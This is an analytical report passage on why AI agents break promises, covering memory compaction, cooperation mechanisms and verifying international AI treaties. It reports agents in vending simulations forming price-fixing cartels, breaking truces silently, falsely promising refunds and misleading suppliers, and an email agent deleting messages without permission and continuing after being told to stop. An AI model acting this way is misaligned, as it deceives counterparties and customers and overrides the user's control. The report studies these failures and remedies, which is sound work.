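Temptation also makes an agent's memory harder to interpret. If Blue recites its truce with Red and attacks anyway, the attack could be a lapse or a deliberate breach. To tell which, researchers could rerun the turn with and without the truce while varying how much Blue would gain by attacking. If the truce never changes how often Blue attacks, Blue probably isn't applying it. If the truce prevents attacks when the gain is small but not when it is large, Blue is probably weighing its promise against the gain and breaking it deliberately. Repeating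 the test with older truces would show whether Blue gives a promise less weight as time passes.

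## Long-running agents in use, and what helps them keep commitments

Agents now run small shops, sort email and write software for hours at a time, and they make promises to customers, suppliers and colleagues. Some of these promises fail because the agent had no means of doing what it said, rather than because it forgot or was tempted to break its word.

### Promises with nothing behind them

A chatbot that says it will remind you tomorrow usually doesn't run again until you write to it, so no reminder will come. *Empty Commitments* measured how often models make promises like this by sending 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder, a callback or a preference to remember next time, to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A checker based on GPT-6.1 Sol looked for three kinds of failure: promising something impossible, claiming to have done something the model hadn't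 done, and promising something possible without calling the tool that would do it.

When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run again, 45.9% of their responses failed. With a scheduler, 14.8% did. The researchers tested GPT-6.1 Sol separately, and it failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools, mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked. (It was also grading its own replies.)

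The 45.9% failure rate probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. The researchers found almost no such requests in public chat logs, so they wrote more than half of the requests themselves, and these failed about twice as often as requests adapted from voice-assistant commands (51.7%, compared with 26.2%). The checker also flagged some replies that human reviewers considered harmless, but even if all such disagreements were false alarms, the overall rate would still be at least 31.5%.

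The researchers then tried three remedies on the open models:

| Change in percentage points | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

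Rewriting did best, but it only makes the reply honest. The user still doesn't get the reminder.

Suppose an agent in a strategy game agrees to a truce until turn 20 but writes nothing in its diary. It could keep the promise, but it has done nothing to make that likely. With a scheduler available, the open models similarly made promises they could keep but didn't call the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call, and none of the remedies made them call it more reliably.

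### Deals between vending machines

The best-documented business deals between agents come from Andon Labs, a company that tests how models run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

In a test reported in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and it immediately cut its price to $2.14. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian retelling of the same report, adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the lower price, and GPT-5.6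 Sol asked the simulated management to punish it for the price cut.

The promise was too recent for forgetting to be a plausible explanation, but GPT-5.6 Sol had an incentive to undercut the others. Suppose customers always buy from the cheapest machine and divide equally when prices are the same. At $2.15, each model earns a third of 65 cents on every bottle sold at the location, or about 21.7 cents. If GPT-5.6 Sol charges a cent less, it earns 64 cents on every bottle until the others respond. If they only match its price, each model then earns 21.3 cents, and it would take 127 days of these slightly lower profits to cancel out the gain from one day of undercutting. Repeated dealings deter cheating only if the response substantially reduces the cheater's profits, and matching a one-cent cut barely reduces them.

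TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports Andon Labs' count of broken truces across all runs: 11 for Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts aren't break rates, because a model that made more truces had more to break. TechFeed, a Japanese site citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 ended one truce with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi's prices. If this is right, Kimi was worse off than if Opus 5 had announced its withdrawal, because Kimi kept its prices up relying on a truce that had ended.

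We also probably shouldn't want agents to keep these particular promises. A price floor agreed between competitors is generally illegal, and Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Breaking the agreement hurt the other sellers but helped customers.

Promises to customers and suppliers don't have this complication. TechFeed mentions that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, falsely promised customers refunds. Claude World, another secondary source, quotes Opus 4.6's end-of-year review, which listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes. Opus 5 mostly ignored complaints and paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to take off sale, and that Claude Opus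 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed.

Andon Labs picked these cases out of long runs, so they don't show how often agents keep such promises. But its test for lying is sensible, which makes the cases more informative. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. The first condition is a little too loose, since a model can overlook something in its context, but a similar test would be useful for broken promises.

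Conduct has also varied a lot from one model to the next, so a good record for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing than in earlier Claude models and no deception. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned, and found price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

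All of these agents had instructions to make money in a simulation. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small real shop in its office, an experiment called Project Vend. Claude had almost the opposite problem there, agreeing to changes that gave the shop nothing in return. In the account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), employees talked Claude into handing out discount codes, and it then let many others use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. Because Claude consented, this was renegotiation and not a breach. An agent like this would probably keep a truce with Red until Red asked for better terms, and then agree to them.

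### An instruction that a summary removed

In early 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, asked an agent running on the program OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to," as quoted by Willison. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to shorten the agent's context, and Yue says the agent lost her instruction as a result. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent then began trashing and archiving hundreds of emails.

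Screenshots confirm that the agent kept issuing commands while Yue repeatedly told it to stop. Only her account supports the explanation, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* presents it as something she reported. It plausibly explains why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after she sent new messages telling it to stop, unless the program was slow to pass them on.

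Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction. Its answer could not show whether it had remembered before she asked, because her question put the instruction back into its context.

### What summaries leave out

The step Yue blamed is called compaction. When an agent's text nears the limit of the context window, the harness asks a model to summarize the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary. A longer window delays compaction but doesn't replace memory. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish between how much text a model can read at once and whether the system around it preserves information for much later steps.

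Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied whether rules survive repeated compaction. Their agents had to rebuild a computer program without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. These rules appeared once, at the start. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

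About 36% of the rules remained after ten summaries, which corresponds to a loss of about 7% per summary after the first. If every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first, fewer than 3% would have remained. A rule that survives the first summary seems to have a much better chance of surviving the next. However, some models needed more summaries than others, so the mix of models changes as the number of summaries increases. Losses also varied widely by model. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

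Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which a user had given instructions before a compaction. The summary preserved 81% of the 269 instructions, but it lost some kinds far more often than others:

| Type of instruction | Share lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that models write summaries to help themselves continue the task, and that a model can continue without a prohibition but needs it to continue correctly. An agent can also recover many instructions about what to build by looking at its own files. A truce is a kind of prohibition, so a summary may leave it out, and the agent can't recover it by looking at the board. The board on turn 14 shows where Blue's armies are, but not that Blue promised to keep them out of Red's territory.

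Developers may not notice when summaries lose rules. The task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the researchers forced earlier and more frequent compactions, even though rules were disappearing from the summaries. But missing rules didn't explain why agents cheated in this experiment, because the cheating began before the first compaction. The study is strong evidence that summaries lose rules, but it doesn't show how many violations result.

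Other estimates of the loss are much higher. Salle and colleagues cite *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) as finding that users' side constraints, such as an order not to delete emails without confirmation, survived only about 17% of the time. That study mostly used open models with smaller context windows and cut conversations off at a set length, whereas the 81% comes from coding sessions as they happened. The estimates vary so much that anyone running an agent would have to measure the rate for their own model and harness.

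### Keeping obligations out of the summary

One remedy is to protect obligations from the summarizer. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a separate program that extracts users' constraints and stores them apart from the summary. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested a simpler version, using an existing compression tool and then putting back any constraints that a text search had found in the original:

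| Length after compression | Constraints kept by the tool alone | Constraints kept after putting them back |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the original | 55% | 83% |
| 25% | 18% | 65% |
| 10% | 2% | 60% |

The search still missed many of these constraints, even though they came from agents' configuration files, where rules tend to be easy to recognize. A truce that emerges from a long, friendly exchange would probably be harder to find.

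*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends also keeping the raw records in an external store, because each round of compression discards details that came up rarely. A truce agreed on turn 3 and not mentioned since is one such detail. But a complete archive helps only if the agent looks in the right place. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was, its task scores didn't improve.

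Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, tries to help similarity searches find old messages that share few words with the current one. Groff's system keeps a ledger of commitments, each with a date or a condition, and ranks old messages by

$$\text{similarity} \times (1 + 0.3\,b)$$

where $b$ is 1 if the message is linked to an open commitment that has now fallen due, and 0 otherwise. A message with a similarity of 0.50 would score 0.65 when its commitment fell due, overtaking an irrelevant message at 0.60.

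In 22 difficult cases, ordinary search never put the relevant message among its top five results, while the adjusted search did so 95% of the time. In 53 attempts, the adjusted search also never promoted a commitment that had already been resolved. These results are upper bounds because the test supplied a perfect ledger. Only 17 to 29% of the cases written without tuning them to be hard were difficult.

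*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined both ideas. Its agents carry forward a short state, with a field for remaining obligations, while a trained selector retrieves exact details from an archive when they become relevant. Across three benchmarks and three models, the agents completed 75.7% of their tasks, 13.3 percentage points more than agents that received their full history. Although the obligations were steps in the agent's own task rather than promises to a rival, the result suggests that a short record can work better than a complete one. That would also help in the repeated social dilemmas, where long histories made agents less cooperative.

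### Changing the game instead of the agent

A better memory won't help if an agent remembers its promise but chooses to break it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms for giving agents an incentive to cooperate. Six models played one another in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. Without any of these mechanisms, all the models defected throughout.

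In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The mechanisms change the calculation in different ways:

- With repetition, the same players meet again and can see what happened before. Permanent retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50%.
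- With reputation, players meet new partners each round but can see their partners' past interactions.
- With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them under a published rule. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players have delegated to it and otherwise defects for whoever has. If Red delegates, Blue gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself.
- With contracts, players agree to payments that depend on their actions. If each must pay the other 1.5 points for defecting, cooperation is better whatever the other player does (2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector).

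All four can in theory support cooperation between selfish players. Contracts and mediation worked best in practice, and repetition produced far less cooperation when partners varied.

A likely reason is that changing partners leaves punishment to strangers. Suppose each new partner punishes a known cheater with probability $q$ and otherwise cooperates. An agent that defects every time gets 3 points in the first round and an average of $3 - 2q$ in each later one, compared with a steady 2 for cooperating. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperation pays only when

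$$\delta q \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If a quarter of new partners fail to punish cheaters, δ must be at least 0.67. If more than half fail to, cheating is the better choice at any δ. New partners also have to interpret the record correctly, because a player who defected may have been punishing a cheater. If others punish that player for it, nobody will want to enforce the norm.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common. Cooperation increased under these mechanisms, so selection for high payoffs doesn't necessarily favor cheating. But in Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy games with unenforced contracts, agents that broke their contracts won more often unless enough others punished them.

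Contracts and mediation also help long-running agents because they don't depend on the agent's memory. A payment is due even if the agent has forgotten the contract. For the same reason, *CoopEval* doesn't show whether its models would keep an agreement that nobody enforced.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Each remedy works against some failures and not others, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others:

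| Failure | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent promises something it can't do | Tell it what it can do, and check its replies | Tested on single replies |
| The promise disappears from its text | Keep a record outside the context | Tested on tasks and office requests, but not with rivals |
| The promise is there but the agent doesn't apply it | Show the record just before a relevant action | Reminders tested; linking them to particular actions inferred |
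| The agent accepts a release from the wrong party | State who may release it | Tested on office assistants |
| The agent breaks a contract for gain | Instruct it to comply, or make future deals depend on compliance | Instruction and warning tested in simulated contracts |
| One side has nothing left to lose | Hold payment until performance | Enforced payments tested in short games; holding payment inferred |
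| Nobody notices a late breach | Check more closely once a breach becomes profitable | Inferred |

A useful record would state what the agent promised, to whom, until when, on what conditions and who can release the agent from the promise. It also has to be updated when the agreement changes. In Wei and colleagues' office tests, agents made mistakes when a note still listed a canceled promise or a ledger falsely recorded a release. For agreements between two parties, a shared record that neither can edit alone would probably be safer. It would also settle disputes like the ones Opus 5.5 had with its suppliers.

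Showing an agent the record of its agreements at the right time should be easier in a strategy game than in ordinary conversation, because the agent's orders indicate which agreements are relevant. If Blue orders an attack on one of Red's provinces, the harness can look up any agreement between them, show it to Blue, and prompt Blue to confirm the order. If Blue confirms the attack after being shown a truce, we can be fairly sure that the breach was deliberate. Nobody seems to have tested this design, which would help identify deliberate breaches and might also discourage some.

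Holding the payment until the work was done would have removed much of the temptation to break the catering contract in ContractSim. If the customer had deposited the full $180 with a third party that paid out $36 for each of the five deliveries, the caterer would have received $72 for the last two instead of $7. That would have more than covered the ingredients, and the customer couldn't have withheld its final payment. But the caterer might need an advance to buy its first ingredients, and somebody would have to verify each delivery.

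Checks near the end of a deal should be timed to when a party gains a reason to break it, rather than to the end date. The caterer's reason to stop appeared four weeks before the contract ended. The Diplomacy agent that Kramár and colleagues tuned to cheat at the best moment did so on average around turn 82 of 101, so a check on the final turn would have come much too late. Checks also need consequences. TechRepublic reports that in the vending simulation, emails to management always received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened, so an agent had little reason to fear a complaint.

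Operators can't tell from these remedies how long a particular agent will keep its promises. Finding out would require a test that varies the number of turns between promise and performance, the number of compactions in between, and the gain from cheating. Existing tests vary the interval only in tasks where the agent has nothing to gain by breaking its word, and they often use few runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the follow-through rate from 90% to 80%, a test needs about 200 runs at each interval. Replaying one saved turn repeatedly takes much less compute than playing 200 long games, but it would measure the agent's behavior only in that position. A truce that holds there might still fail where the border is undefended.

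## What the evidence means for verifying treaties on AI

A company can read its own agent's logs and replay the agent's turns to find out why it broke a promise. Governments normally can't do this with each other's agents, so they would need other ways to check compliance with a treaty on AI. How much the evidence from games helps them depends on who makes the promise and who has to carry it out.

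### Three kinds of agreement

The phrase "AI treaty" could cover three quite different arrangements:

- Governments can promise each other something about AI, such as not training models above a certain size. Here people and institutions make the promise, and AI is only its subject.
- A state can use AI agents to negotiate or carry out a treaty on any subject. An agent might draft terms, answer inspectors' questions, or schedule work in a data center that the treaty limits. The state makes the promise, but the agent's actions may break it.
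- AI systems can make agreements with each other, as the vending-machine agents did when they set a price floor. No government has to sign such an agreement or even know about it.

The game evidence applies directly to agents working for states and to agreements between AI systems, because in both cases a language model has to apply an earlier promise when it acts. It applies to treaties between governments only by analogy. The reasoning about incentives holds for any player, but a language model can also lose track of an agreement because a summary left it out, and a foreign ministry doesn't lose treaties that way. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 35% break rate in Diplomacy therefore can't be used to estimate how often China or the United States would violate a treaty.

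### How governments would check each other

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the state that must demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. Satellites and spies can show the Verifier roughly how many data centers and power stations the Prover is building. They reveal little about what the chips in those data centers are computing, so the Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation to check that.

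Most proposals for verifying AI treaties focus on AI chips because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier has to confirm both that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses.

Verification starts with declarations, in which a state reports its chips, where they are and what they are doing. Declarations give inspectors specific claims to test, and a false declaration is usually easier to prove than a secret training run. But as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks.

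*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways of checking where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Or a chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. This method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another machine could then answer in its place.

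The next step is compute accounting, in which a data center shows that it had too little unexplained chip time to break the rules. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can confirm how it used 6.9 million of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the other 300,000 chip-hours could supply about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations, this data center couldn't have broken it alone that month, but 24 data centers with similar gaps could have done so together. This is why Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

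The Verifier can check the declared work by rerunning a random sample and comparing the results. If 1% of the declared jobs are false, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one false job. However, a cheater may design false jobs to pass this test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting them as an unsolved problem. The reruns also need a data center that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to arrange.

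Devices outside the chips could provide further evidence. Power meters can show whether a data center's electricity use fits its declared work, and network taps can record the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between a data center and the outside world. Another option is to limit that link, so that a group of, say, 128 chips can answer users' questions but can't exchange data fast enough to join a larger training run.

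None of these devices would find chips that a state had never declared. Finding them depends on tracking chips from the factory, on intelligence agencies, and on whistleblowers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide chips under the sea and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews with staff to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. This caution seems right for a state that can punish informers severely, though even there a project with thousands of staff would be harder to keep secret than one with fifty.

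### How much of this would work now

Of the technical methods, inspection is the readiest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 which agreements states could verify:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
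|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. The two groups differ mainly in how much access they assume. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, which would often allow physical inspections to substitute for technology that isn't ready. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that the treaty will have to cover that work without exposing it. Their assumption seems closer to relations between the United States and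 China in 2026.

Even with full access, inspectors couldn't settle every question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI arms control with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads differed in a way that trained experts could measure. Inspectors can also measure how much computing went into a model, but they have no comparable test for whether the model is dangerous.

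### How likely detection has to be

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. Suppose a state would gain 10 from secretly breaking a treaty, but if the others caught it, it would lose that gain and pay a further 40 in sanctions and lost cooperation. If $p$ is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

$$10(1-p) - 40p = 10 - 50p$$

Breaking an agreement has a negative expected payoff when the probability of detection $p$ exceeds $G/(G+L)$, where $G$ is the gain if the violation goes undetected and $L$ is the penalty if it is detected. If the penalty is four times the gain, this threshold is 0.2.

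The threshold rises if cheating becomes more valuable. That could easily happen with AI, since better algorithms make the same number of hidden chips more useful. A cheater may also keep what it gained, because nobody can make its researchers forget how to build a model. In that case, the threshold becomes $G/L$. This is what happens if the gain doubles every year while the penalty stays at 40:

| Year | Gain from cheating | Detection needed if the cheater loses its gain | Detection needed if it keeps its gain |
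|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 20 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 40 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 80 | 67% | No chance is high enough |

If a cheater loses its gain, keeping the threshold at 20% would require a penalty that grows with the gain and reaches 320 in the fourth year. Governments may struggle to make such a large threat credible, since sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them.

The alternative is to make detection more likely. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. If each independently had a 10% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 47% chance, enough to deter a gain of up to about 35. But if a cheater could defeat all six by hiding one site well, the chance would stay at 10%, too low to deter even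 a gain of 10.

Time also helps the Verifier, because a large training run takes months and the cheater has to stay hidden throughout. A 3% chance of detection each month adds up to 17% over six months and 31% over a year. However, late detection is less useful, because a cheater that has already finished its model may keep the gain or become too strong for others to punish, just as a betrayed player in a war game cannot retaliate after losing its armies.

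The calculation also leaves out what the cheater believes. A state is deterred by the chance of detection it expects, and it may overestimate its ability to hide. Intelligence agencies make this mistake more likely when they conceal how much they can see.

Some customers in ContractSim withheld only the last payment. A state may likewise comply until cheating becomes worthwhile, so a clean record in year 1 is weak evidence that it will comply in year 4. Inspections should therefore become more frequent as the value of cheating rises, even if nobody has done anything suspicious.

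### What governments had agreed by December 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical mechanisms for checking compliance. In late 2026 the United States and China had the beginnings of some rules, but no such institution or mechanisms.

At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel could help in a crisis, but it relies on each government to report its own accidents.

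The two governments also published different versions of the deal, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's English text calls it "AI". The next talks were due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. These differences do little harm, and translation may explain some of them. But if the governments understood "incident" differently, one could accuse the other of concealing an accident that the other never thought it had to report.

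At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on one of them. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. This kind of ambiguity can be damaging, as it was when the announcements of Llama's agents stopped meaning anything to the other players. Two governments that read the rule differently could each sincerely accuse the other of breaking it.

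Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It would be hard to verify in any case, because a missile looks the same in flight whether or not a person approved the launch. Harack and colleagues expect less progress on military AI than in any other area.

Britain's proposal goes somewhat further. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks, and the public should be able to trust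 that AI is a force for good.

The third guardrail is a form of verification, but it applies to companies. The announcement includes no way for one government to check another, and it leaves open whether experts from one country could inspect developers in another. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

American opposition is the larger obstacle. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A delay in reaching an international agreement could also delay British AI legislation, because the government wants the agreement first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*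 (Business Quarter, 2026).

Researchers have gone much further than governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the agreement because the parties don't trust each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check. Doing so would have helped with Bessent's two versions of the military rule.

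The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that one to two years of work, or more, will produce a layered arrangement of technical exchanges and political oversight rather than a single arms-control treaty. It also notes that China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. Until China has one, American experts may have no counterpart to agree on technical standards with.

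### When an agent carries out a state's promise

Suppose a state promises another state that it will limit training in one of its data centers, and has an AI agent schedule the work there. After several weeks, the agent's context fills up, a summary omits the limit, and the agent starts a job that exceeds it. The other state sees a violation but cannot tell that it was unintentional.

A commitment record that the scheduling software checks before each job could prevent such lapses, but only detection and punishment would deter a state from ordering a violation. A treaty therefore needs separate procedures for lapses and breaches, though a state that cheats will claim that its agent forgot. One solution is to grant leniency only if evidence supports that claim. The state could give inspectors the agent's saved input and let them rerun the decision with the limit restored. If the state refuses,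 inspectors could treat the refusal as a procedural violation and a sign of a more serious one, as Baker and colleagues suggest for other refusals to cooperate.

The rerun is useful only if the inspectors receive the model and input that the state actually used. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar problem for safety tests, where a state might submit one model and deploy another. Secure hardware could confirm that the two models are the same, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

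Scher and Thiergart also suggest building AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. The other government couldn't verify that a system would refuse by asking it. In the repeated social dilemmas, agents announced one action while privately planning another, and in memory tests, models could recite rules that they then broke. A convincing test would observe what the system does many steps into a task, when it has something to gain from a violation.

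Verification may also have to cover agreements that AI systems make among themselves. For example, two states' agents might agree to postpone an inspection even though neither has the authority to change the treaty. Counting chips wouldn't reveal the deal, so governments would need logs of the agents' messages and actions, and a rule about who may change which terms. Sometimes the agreement itself is the danger, as with the vending machines' price floor. The purpose of monitoring is then to find and stop the agreement rather than to make sure the agents comply with it.

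### Whether game results apply to a state's agent

Agents in most of these games were told to win or maximize their payoffs, whereas a government would presumably tell its agent to obey the treaty. When Sajja and colleagues told agents to keep their contracts, unilateral breaches fell, but still occurred in between 3% and 13% of games. The higher break rates in Diplomacy and the social dilemmas are therefore poor predictions of how often a state's agent would cheat.

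Even a 3% breach rate could be too high for a treaty. If a state relied on 20 agents, each with an independent 3% chance of breaching it, there would be a 46% chance that at least one did. A government might also give an agent conflicting instructions. An agent that has to obey a treaty and protect the national interest will face the hardest choice when a violation would be most valuable, and no published experiment has tested such an agent over a long period.

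The objection also does little to weaken the evidence on lapses. The office assistants mishandled promises even though they had nothing to win, and better instructions reduced some of their errors but increased others.

The other government can't see the agent's instructions. Even if it could inspect them once, someone could change them afterward, so verifying the agent's conduct would require checking its instructions repeatedly, as well as its model. This would give treaty inspectors another thing to check in data centers that states are already reluctant to open.
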